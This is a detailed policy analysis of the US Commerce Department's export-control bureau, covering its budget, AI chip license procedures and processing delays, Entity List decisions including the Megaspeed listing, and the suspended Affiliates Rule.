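Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, according to Fortune's August article *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of the bureau's whole 2026 budget in a little over five hours and its 2027 request in about ten.

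Revenue is a poor guide to how many officials BIS needs, since one application can cover a few chips or many thousands. The comparison is more useful for judging what the government could afford. It also suggests how many lawyers and engineers a large exporter can assign to a single license or penalty case, while BIS can spare only a handful.

For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, about $562 million, or 2.4 times as much as BIS. Part of that money pays for antidumping cases and other work that has little to do with promoting exports.

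Recent budget proposals have favored BIS over the International Trade Administration (ITA). The *ITA FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) proposed cutting 509 positions and $194 million from export promotion and work against foreign trade barriers. The House committee's 2027 bill, summarized in *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, would cut ITA to $420 million, less than BIS would receive. The Senate draft would give ITA $590 million.

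These figures don't show that the duty to promote exports is weakening. The pressure to sell AI chips comes mainly from the White House and the Secretary, who need few trade officials to apply it. Alongside the increase for BIS, the House summary lists the order that created the American AI Exports Program among the presidential actions the bill supports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* groups BIS with the trade agencies as an investment in economic growth and states that together they help businesses "compete internationally, protect national security, and grow."

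### Agents or engineers

Kessler has a plausible case for more agents. BIS agents recently helped bring charges over a scheme to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia, and the bureau has only 25 enforcement officials abroad. He told Congress that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", far more than the doubling he requested. But nobody outside the bureau can check how many agents it needs, because BIS hasn't published a workload model.

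Lutnick told House appropriators in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The law firm writing on Mondaq quotes him as saying that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost each year. The 290 agents and their support staff would cost about $152 million, so they would have to bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion a year to match his figures.

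According to Kessler, BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The total depends on a few large cases. Administrative penalties, which BIS imposes itself, came to about $108 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. One case, against the software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of that.

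A budget that depends on fines could also lead agents to favor cases against large American companies, which keep records and can pay. A smuggler's shell company in Malaysia may have neither records nor money, so a case against it might bring in nothing, even if the smuggler did more damage.

The law firm, however, complained that the budget request includes nothing to reduce the backlog of license applications or improve guidance for companies. The firm has an interest in the matter because its clients want faster approvals, but Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point to Bloomberg. He said that staff cuts reduce the bureau's capacity to write rules, foresee their side effects and process licenses on time.

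The staffing record supports this view more strongly than Kessler's. Enforcement positions grew by 44 percent between 2013 and 2024 and have grown since, while Export Administration gained one position and then lost experienced people. Enforcement also needs Export Administration's experts to establish that an item needed a license before prosecutors can bring a case, and to explain why in court. The 38 engineers in the request would mainly do this work for the agents, so they would do little to shorten the queue of applications.

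Hiring more licensing officers might not speed up licensing. The source close to the bureau's operations attributed last year's drop in processed licenses partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Other sources blamed Kessler's insistence on reviewing nearly every license himself. If they are right, more officers would get files to him sooner but wouldn't speed up his reviews. A larger budget also wouldn't persuade experienced staff to stay if the leadership distrusts and sidelines them, as Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, told Bloomberg it does.

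Safety conditions would need fewer people than either side is asking for, but with different skills. Suppose BIS required 200 data centers to report on AI incidents every quarter, and an engineer needed two days to read each report and ask questions about it. The reviews would take 1,600 working days a year, or about seven engineers. Investigating suspicious reports and finding unreported incidents would take far more time. The engineers would also have to understand how AI systems fail, and none of the 448 new positions is for that.

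## How a license application is decided

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to send 2,000 AI servers to a data center company in a country for which the chip rules require a license. The buyer doesn't have validated end-user status, an advance approval that lets trusted data centers receive chips without a separate license for each order. The manufacturer applies through BIS's online system, and BIS registers the application on March 1, 2027.

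President Clinton set the procedure in Executive Order 12981, which the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995) reproduces in its original form. BIS wrote the same steps and deadlines into section 750.4 of the EAR, found in its *Part 750*. The government must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, in this case by May 30.

### Intake and referral

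BIS has nine days for the first step. A licensing officer checks that the manufacturer has classified the servers correctly, asks for missing documents and sends the application back if the shipment needs no license. BIS also considers how reliable each company in the deal is and reviews any available intelligence. It can approve or refuse some types of application on its own at this stage, because the other departments have told it they don't need to see them. Applications for AI servers are unlikely to be among these, so by March 10 BIS sends the file to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

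Each department then has 30 days, until April 9, to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If it hasn't done so by the deadline, BIS can proceed as if the department had no objection.

The EAR describe each department's main concerns. Defense looks at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a longer list that includes missiles, terrorism and human rights abuses by police. None of these descriptions covers accidents caused by AI systems. A department could still propose a safety condition on the servers, but no department is responsible for doing so.

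If nobody objects, BIS can issue the license by about the 39th day. The clock stops while BIS waits for the manufacturer to answer questions or accept proposed conditions. It also stops while officials check on the buyer abroad, or while the State Department asks the buyer's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the servers. According to Mondaq, BIS made only 54 pre-approval checks in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 560 applications it processed in calendar 2025.

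### Who decides when departments disagree

Suppose Defense recommends denial because an investor in the data center has ties to a Chinese cloud company, while State, Energy and BIS want to approve. The case goes to the Operating Committee, where civil servants from the four departments discuss it. In most cases the chair then decides alone, without a vote, within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations.

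The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce employee who makes the first ruling on disputes among the four departments, including Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page names Christopher Williams as the current chair.

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, defended this arrangement in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. She compared the chair to a neutral judge who applies written rules to the facts, and said the arrangement keeps politics out of the decision and prevents any one department from dominating. She was arguing against a House amendment that she believed would have let one department dominate. Its supporters thought that BIS routinely ignored Defense. Kim replied that the vast majority of the chair's recent decisions followed unanimous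 recommendations, and that the chair departed from Defense's advice only when the facts or the regulations didn't support it. She was describing her own decisions, and outsiders can't check her account because the committee's discussions are closed and applicants learn little about who objected.

License applications for some technologies go to a majority vote at this level. The original exceptions were commercial communications satellites and certain jet engine technology, and ECRA added emerging and foundational technologies in 2018. The AI servers would go to a vote only if the government had controlled them as emerging or foundational technologies under that act.

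If the chair approves the servers, Defense has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal. The four departments vote on the appeal, usually through their assistant secretaries. If the vote is tied, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands, so as long as Commerce supports its own chair, Defense needs the votes of both State and Energy to win.

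Commerce's Assistant Secretary for Export Administration chairs this second committee. In April 2026, according to the Bloomberg story in TTNews, the post had no permanent holder because the White House had withdrawn its nominee, and the acting head was about to move to another job in the department.

Defense could appeal again, to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. It also decides by majority vote. The Secretary of Commerce chairs it but has only one vote. The executive order requires the Board to consider the domestic economy as well as national security and foreign policy, so the interest in selling abroad is formally part of its decision. If the servers belonged to a project that Lutnick had selected for the American AI Exports Program, he would chair the Board's review of a project he had chosen. A department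 that loses there has five days to appeal to the President.

| Step | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total | Can other departments outvote Commerce? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | BIS | 9 | 9 | No |
| Review by Defense, State and Energy | Each department recommends | 30 | 39 | No, but an objection sends the case to the Operating Committee |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce employee | 14 | 53 | Only for a few technologies |
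| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of four departments | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 | Yes, if all three agree |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of four secretaries | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 | Yes |
| President | The President | 5 to appeal | 90 | The President can overrule all four |

The deadlines for the separate steps add up to exactly 90 days, so the limit allows for a case that goes through every appeal. A case without a dispute should take less than half as long.

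Kim estimated that about 1 percent of applications reach the Operating Committee and that 5 to 10 percent of those go on to the Advisory Committee. At the 2023 volume, that would be about 380 cases a year in the Operating Committee and 20 to 40 in the Advisory Committee. She expected the numbers to grow as the rules on China became more complicated.

When BIS plans to deny a license, it sends the manufacturer a written notice giving the legal basis and, where secrecy allows, the reasons. The manufacturer has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS changes its decision. The manufacturer can then appeal within the bureau, and the Under Secretary decides the appeal.

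### What the reviewing departments can see

Defense, State and Energy can object to a license application, but they may not see all the relevant information BIS has. BIS works on applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified system run by Defense. GAO found that the classified system lacks some of the most useful material, including BIS's reports on whether a foreign buyer is genuine and how likely it is to divert the goods. BIS keeps those reports on a separate classified website that only a few people in the other departments can use. Energy officials said they don't always know that a report exists, so they may not know to look for it.

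In the example, an Energy reviewer could recommend approving the 2,000 servers without learning that BIS had a report on the data center's investors.

Officials told GAO that they sometimes recommend denial just to send a case to the Operating Committee, because BIS shares more information before the committee's meetings. The 1 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often departments actually disagree. Several officials in a department can also spend weeks getting a file that BIS could have attached to the application.

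BIS agreed that no single system contains everything reviewers need. It had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernizing its technology, and it told GAO that improving the shared system was Defense's responsibility. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to work with the other departments on access.

### Conditions that BIS removed

GAO also reported that Defense officials had named seven licenses from which BIS removed one or more conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed on them. BIS had not consulted the departments that proposed those conditions. Defense learned of the changes only when its staff looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and other countries.

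BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said it had eventually imposed conditions on the other two. It said the conditions in three of the five cases repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those in the remaining two concerned items or uses that weren't part of the transaction. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent the other departments in November 2014, which introduced a standard opening statement for every license. The statement was meant to make conditions that merely restated the EAR unnecessary, because they had confused some exporters.

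That is a reasonable aim, and seven licenses are very few among the tens of thousands BIS processes each year. GAO didn't report that any of the removals had led to a diversion. But Defense disputes that the memorandum allows BIS to remove a condition without asking, and it found these removals by chance, so nobody knows how many other conditions BIS has removed. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that conflict with the memorandum and to send them to the dispute process instead. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because the seven licenses had already been through that process when BIS changed them. In June 2025 Commerce accepted recommendations to consult the other departments before changing their conditions and to agree with them on written guidance.

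BIS can also more easily show that a buyer knew its duty and violated it when the duty is a condition in the license rather than a promise in the application, because the EAR require the exporter to tell the buyer about the conditions that apply to it. A license is void if the exporter lied to get it, but a buyer may make a promise in good faith and break it a year later.

This matters for safety conditions. BIS is not hiring people with expertise in how AI systems fail, so another department would probably write them. Suppose Energy recommends approving the 2,000 servers only if the data center reports serious AI incidents within three days, and the Operating Committee agrees. A licensing officer sees that the buyer promises in the application to "follow responsible AI practices," decides that the condition repeats this promise, and deletes it. BIS issues the license without the condition,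 and the servers arrive. Energy receives no incident reports, just as it would if the condition were in force and nothing had gone wrong.

### Processing times and the queue

In fiscal 2023 BIS took 38 days on average to process an application, about the time the procedure allows for an undisputed case. It approved 85 percent of the 37,943 applications and denied 2 percent, or about 760. The remaining 13 percent, nearly 5,000, presumably went back to the applicants without a decision. The low denial rate is a poor measure of how strict BIS was, because BIS can also return a doubtful application or approve it with conditions, and companies seldom apply for licenses they expect it to refuse.

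In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported about 30,500 applications for the calendar year, with an average of 62 days each. The bureau called this expeditious, noting that the average was well below 90 days and close to the 60 days of 2024, despite the government shutdown.

If the 2024 figure of 60 days is right, most of the slowdown since 2023 came before Trump returned to office. Critics usually leave 2024 out. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, compared the 62 days with the 38 days of 2023. She also asked for the bureau's annual report for 2024, which would help outsiders check the 60-day figure.

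Bloomberg's April 2026 story gives an average of 76 days, but that figure is for the first half of 2025. It comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association and covers its members' licenses to sell chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A person familiar with the bureau's operations replied that chip sales to allies need a license only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. That would make these cases harder than average, which might explain some of the delay.

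The averages can also be used to estimate how many applications were pending at once. In a steady queue, that number equals the applications handled per day multiplied by the average wait in days. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed about 104 applications a day and took an average of 38 days on each, so about 3,950 were pending on a typical day. In 2025, it processed about 84 a day, a fifth fewer, and took an average of 62 days, so about 5,180 were pending, nearly a third more.

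The true number for 2025 is probably higher, because the average covers only applications that BIS has finished with. If BIS put 1,000 applications on hold indefinitely, the queue would grow by 1,000 while the average stayed the same. The average might fall, since the hardest cases would no longer count toward it.

The calculation also assumes that BIS finishes applications about as fast as new ones arrive, and in 2025 it probably didn't. Bloomberg's sources said the number of licenses processed fell by about 25 percent that year, while the person familiar with the bureau's operations said applications fell by 15 percent. If both are right, and BIS had kept up with new applications in 2024, it received roughly 34,600 applications in 2025 and finished 30,500. That would have left about 4,000 more undecided at the end of the year than at the start.

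### The Under Secretary's review

Delays under the current administration began before Kessler took office. In February 2025 James Rockas, then acting Under Secretary, asked to review licenses to check that they matched the new administration's policy, and licensing officers put many applications on hold, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*. The Semiconductor Industry Association told its members that its sources knew of no formal freeze. But Bloomberg reporters examined photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures, which supported a source's account that officers had been told to suspend all processing and that the pause was still in effect in March.

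Kessler took over that month. He now has an IT system that speeds up his reviews of nearly every license and lets him block any of them, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. Earlier Under Secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications. Bloomberg also reports that when companies complained about delays, he told them to call him to get a license approved.

He can't be reading most of the files closely. At 30,500 applications a year, BIS handles about 120 each working day, and five minutes on each would take him ten hours. He more likely passes most of them quickly and holds the ones that worry him.

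The EAR give the Under Secretary a role in appeals but none in reviewing applications before an appeal. But he has the Secretary's powers under ECRA, and the executive order leaves final decisions on licenses to the Secretary, so he can probably review any application he wants. A new Under Secretary who thought his predecessors had approved too much would have good reason to do so, at least for chips.

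Holding an application doesn't trigger any of the procedure's safeguards. A denial comes with reasons and a right of appeal, and a department that disagrees with the Operating Committee's decision can take it to a vote. But if Defense, State and Energy all recommend approval and Kessler then holds the application, there is no decision to appeal. Under the order, a cabinet secretary could ask the Review Board to take up the case, but is unlikely to do so for one shipment of servers. If Kessler eventually denies the application, the manufacturer has to appeal to him.

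In her letter, Warren asked Commerce whether he reviews applications himself and whether the two dispute committees still meet regularly. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that BIS staff struggled to get his office's approval even to attend meetings with other agencies. If those meetings have become rarer, the other departments have lost some of their influence without any change in the voting rules.

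Kessler told an all-staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the bureau's statistics showed no change in license issuance. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that some of the audience groaned. The person familiar with the bureau's operations called their account false and said that closer control by the administration had not caused a backlog.

Holds can also work against Commerce's duty to promote exports. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licenses for its H20 chip, and Lutnick confirmed that sales to China would be allowed. About two weeks later, sources told Reuters that BIS had still not issued any licenses.

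### What companies report

In July 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed its members about licensing (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). About two-thirds of the companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. More than half said similar licenses used to take one to three months. Thirty percent thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, while 47 percent thought the same of the other departments involved.

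Only 31 companies took part in the survey, and not all answered every question. The most quoted result, that 95 percent complain of long reviews, appears to mean 20 of 21 companies. The figures on lost sales, such as the 73 percent that lost business to Chinese competitors, are consistent with only 11 answers. The council wants faster approvals, and members with delayed applications had the most reason to respond.

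A survey conducted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) between January and March 2026 had similar results. It also had 31 respondents, mostly large semiconductor firms that three trade associations had contacted. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for the 20 companies with China as a main market and 135 for seven others. Several respondents believed that BIS was holding China cases at the final approval stage until its leaders settled on a policy. CSIS acknowledged that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Kate Koren, the former BIS official, co-wrote the paper.

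These long waits are consistent with the bureau's average of 62 days. If nine in ten applications took 45 days and the tenth took 215 days, the average would be 62. The applications that companies complain about may be a small share of the total and still include most of the valuable ones.

The surveys don't show whether the delays are a fault. A Commerce spokesperson told Reuters in August 2025 that BIS "will no longer rubber-stamp license applications that raise grave questions of national security." The White House also referred to rubber-stamping in April 2026, when it praised the bureau's "hands-on approach." Both statements came before the Business Council's survey, but they give the administration's defense. BIS granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq, which is some evidence of stricter decisions.

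The defense would be stronger if the delays fell mainly on risky sales, but the evidence for that is mixed. China cases do seem to take longest, but the hold of early 2025 was much broader. Companies also can't tell whether an application is being carefully reviewed or has been forgotten. Some firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to learn where their applications stood, which a small exporter may not be able to afford. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) still described Commerce as engaging less with industry while it emphasizes enforcement.

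### The 90-day limit

The 90-day limit comes from the executive order and the EAR, although BIS, Warren and the Business Council all call it statutory. The U.S. Code requires decisions "in an expeditious manner" and openness with applicants about the status of their cases. Congress also expressed a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that BIS should follow the order's procedures and generally decide within 30 days.

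A company that has waited a year can do little about it. Clinton's order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and ECRA leaves companies little room to sue. A president could also lengthen the deadline by signing a new order.

Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. A law from August 2025 requires BIS to report every year on license applications involving companies on the Entity List and a similar list of military buyers, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa introduced in April, would require BIS to report every quarter how many applications were on hold and how many had been pending for 90 days or more, along with median as well as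 average times. Those figures would include the unfinished cases that the current average leaves out.

The bill would also put the 90-day limit into ECRA, but only as a date by which the Secretary "should" decide. If there is no decision after 120 days, the Secretary "shall" tell the applicant why. The bill would require licensing officers with relevant expertise to play "an essential role" in every review, but it would not stop an Under Secretary from holding an application after those officers had finished reviewing it.

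## How companies are listed and rules are written

A license decision applies to one transaction. The government can restrict what a foreign company buys from any supplier by adding it to the Entity List, and can restrict a whole class of buyers by changing the EAR. BIS publishes both kinds of change, but the other departments have more formal power over the list than over licenses.

### The End-User Review Committee

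An interagency body called the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the EAR sets the committee's procedure and lists its members as Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate," Treasury. Commerce chairs the committee, which can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry.

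Suppose the State Department wants to list a server dealer in Malaysia.

1. State sends a proposal to the chair, who circulates it to the other members.
2. The committee votes within 30 days of that date, unless all the members agree to postpone.
3. A department that dislikes the result can appeal through the same levels as in a license dispute, up to the President.
4. The chair passes the final decision to BIS, which drafts the new entry and publishes it in the Federal Register. The usual interagency review of new rules doesn't apply.

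Unlike the chair of the Operating Committee, the chair of this committee can't decide a case alone. A tied vote moves the case up a level, and it can go as far as the President, whereas a tie in a license dispute can leave a Commerce official's ruling in place. Commerce therefore can't block a listing just by voting against it.

Commerce can delay a listing, however. The 30 days for a vote start when the chair circulates the proposal, and the regulation sets no deadline for circulating it or for BIS to draft and publish the entry. A department can appeal only if it is dissatisfied with a vote, so State cannot appeal if the chair never circulates its proposal. State can complain to the White House, but that depends on political influence, which the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

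A company that wants to get off the list writes to the committee's chair, and the committee votes on the request. If any department objects, the company stays on. Another department could apparently appeal and win by majority vote, but the company can't appeal within the bureau. If BIS used the list to enforce safety conditions, a data center that had hidden an AI incident and then reformed would need State, Defense, Energy and Commerce all to accept that it had changed.

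The committee can also notify a party by letter instead of publishing a listing. The count of published listings therefore leaves out some of the committee's decisions, and nobody outside the government can tell how many.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, is the best-known test of this procedure. Published estimates of its Nvidia hardware purchases range from $4.8 billion to $13 billion. US authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and in November 2026 that it does lawful business and complies with US export controls.

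BIS opened an investigation in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarizes the Commerce and Justice Departments' joint statement of November 17, 2026, on what followed. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.

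The New York Times gave a less flattering account of the transfer, reporting that Kessler had stopped the Commerce investigation after Nvidia intervened, according to *Nvidia China Chip Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. A spokesman for Lutnick has called any allegation that the Secretary interfered in cases "completely false."

Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. A listing in 2025 would mainly have affected purchases from other suppliers, such as server makers and resellers, which Nvidia's internal list didn't bind. The government can have a good reason to wait, because a listed company learns that investigators are watching it. But Megaspeed was publicly denying the accusations by December 2025, so there was little left to conceal.

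Axios reported that other parts of the administration had pushed for the listing and that Lutnick had held it up. By its account, which RedState relays, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips in May, in August and on November 5, 2026. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly argued that new restrictions would start a trade war with China. When Trump decided against him, he offered to come back with options. Axios relied on anonymous sources. Commerce denied that the confrontation took place and called Axios's reports "inaccurate and false," according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia scandal* (2026).

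Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed part of this on CNBC on November 13. He said that Treasury, War (the Defense Department), State and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He told the interviewer to ask Commerce about its internal processes.

The Trade Representative has no seat on the End-User Review Committee. If Treasury took part, Treasury, State and Defense had three of five votes, enough to list Megaspeed without Commerce or Energy. If Treasury didn't, State and Defense had two of four. A tie would have sent the case up toward a President who, if Axios is right, wanted to act. So if Bessent described the departments' positions correctly, either the case stalled at a step where the rules set no deadline, or no department made a formal proposal. The arguments Axios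 described took place among cabinet secretaries at the White House, outside the committee. In her July letter to Lutnick and Kessler, Senator Warren had already asked whether the committee was meeting regularly.

Commerce hasn't publicly explained the delay in listing Megaspeed. In response to the charge that BIS ignored the company, a spokesperson told Politico that Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" about the bureau's work on diversion schemes, including its work on Megaspeed since late 2024, according to The Daily Beast's *Embattled Trump Goon Vows Public Showdown in Wild Crashout*.

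### The listing of November 23

BIS listed Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on November 23, 2026, ten days after Bessent's interview. The rule took effect that day and appeared in the Federal Register on November 25. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. It will review any license application to supply them with a presumption of denial.

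A listing doesn't establish that a company committed a crime. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, owns one of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore. It called Apex's inclusion a mistake and said it had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under Biden, criticized BIS for leaving "Footnote 4" out of the entries. That label extends a listing to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip is made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with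 US trade ban*.

BIS seems to be right about the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide, and the listing adds the presumption of denial. Less powerful foreign-made chips may fall outside that rule, so the footnote could matter for them. McGuire said the omission could have been an oversight or deliberate. Either way, whoever drafts an entry can affect how much it restricts even after the committee has voted.

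Congress and Commerce's inspector general are now examining the delay. The inspector general opened an evaluation of the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on November 20, and House Democrats are investigating what influence Nvidia had on the Megaspeed case. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision on listing within 30 days. The rules already require a vote within 30 days of circulation, so such a law would help only if the deadline ran from the original proposal and also covered publication.

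Lutnick had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. On December 1 he seemed to back out of appearances scheduled for that day, and on December 2 he agreed to a public hearing on December 17. On December 3 the committee voted to subpoena him if he doesn't come, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*.

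As of December 3, no top Commerce official had lost his job over the matter. Trump has publicly backed Lutnick, and Kessler still runs BIS. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 amid scrutiny of his company's ties to Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him on the day of the listing.

### Thirteen months without additions

BIS added 463 parties to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023. The second Trump administration also used the list at first, adding 80 parties in March 2025, and Kessler then called the list "one of many powerful tools." In September it added 32 more, 23 of them Chinese companies, during trade talks with China. By then the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, which researches sanctions and export control risks.

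BIS made further additions on October 9, 2025, and then none until it listed Megaspeed more than 13 months later. A former Commerce official told CBS News, for *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that BIS had not gone a full year without additions since 2008. Another former employee called the pause "a complete stop" and said that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, but that their directors had taken no action. In her letter, Warren counted only four BIS notices of any kind in the Federal Register in 2026 up to late July, which she called the lowest number in 24 years.

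The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) recounts a June 2026 Reuters report that the government had held off listing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company; CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker; and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. According to Reuters, the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The seven listings of November 23 therefore made little difference to the backlog.

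BIS could still make some changes to the list after October 2025. Effective November 10, BIS (2025) removed one Chinese entity and six aliases of another, saying that additional information showed they posed no significant risk. A removal normally requires every department on the committee to agree, so the departments could evidently still reach a decision. On the same day, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce with China. The timing may be a coincidence, and BIS gave no sign that the truce was the reason for the removals.

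### The Affiliates Rule

A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, so listing the parent traditionally left exporters free to sell to the subsidiary. The government listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023. Two years later it added six Inspur subsidiaries, including some that had helped the group get around the original restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

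BIS tried to end this problem on September 29, 2025. It said in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that the new rule closed "a significant loophole." The Affiliates Rule automatically applies the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least half. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a buyer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. Only ownership counts, so a listed company with a 40 percent stake and most of the board seats doesn't trigger the rule.

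Exporters would have to find out who owns their customers instead of checking names against a list. An exporter that knows a listed party may own part of a buyer but can't determine the share might need a license. BIS borrowed the ownership test from Treasury, which has long applied a similar one to its financial sanctions.

The rule was in force for six weeks. On November 1, 2025, after Trump and Xi met, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. BIS formally suspended it in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), under which the rule would return automatically on November 10, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the delay one of the administration's key concessions. In exchange, China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals.

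The rule didn't return on that date. Bessent announced on September 23, 2026, that the truce would run through January 10, 2027. BIS had published nothing about the rule when *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a law firm's article in The National Law Review, advised companies to assume that it might come back. On November 5, four days before the suspension would have ended, BIS extended it to match the truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no substantive reason for the extension. BIS also hasn't yet considered the public comments it received on the rule.

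As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is still part of the regulations but has no effect until at least January 10. Companies have to choose between paying for ownership checks they may never need and being unprepared if the rule takes effect again.

The suspension also weakens every new listing. If the rule were in force and Megaspeed owned at least half of its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, listing Megaspeed would have covered Speedmatrix automatically. Instead, BIS had to list Speedmatrix by name, and it will have to do the same for any new subsidiary. The rule extends to a listed company's subsidiaries but not to its owners, so BIS would have had to name Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, in any case. An operator that lost its access to chips for breaking a safety condition could also get them through an unlisted subsidiary.

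### Who wrote the November 2026 chip rule

BIS normally drafts changes to the EAR and then sends them to other departments for review. The End-User Review Committee can propose a change that goes beyond the list, but its vote is only a recommendation. On November 15, 2026, two days after Bessent's interview, BIS announced the rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. BIS described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council.

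Neither Treasury nor the National Security Council has a regular role in writing export controls. Treasury isn't one of the departments that review license applications, and the Council is a White House body that can't issue regulations. Under ECRA, the rule is legally the bureau's.

BIS didn't explain why it named Treasury and the White House as the rule's authors. It may have wanted to give them credit or to direct exporters' complaints to them. Directing complaints seems the more likely motive because the statement came in the same week as Bessent's criticism, but this is a guess.

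Exporters will bring their questions about the rule to BIS, whose officials must interpret wording that others wrote and decide how strictly to apply it. The same would be true of a safety condition that another department wrote. The November rule shows that the White House can get such a rule published quickly despite Commerce's apparent reluctance, but not that a reluctant bureau would then enforce it.

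### Why the listings stopped

Commerce's duty to promote exports, the President's trade diplomacy and a staff shortage could each explain the 13-month gap, and different companies may have gone unlisted for different reasons.

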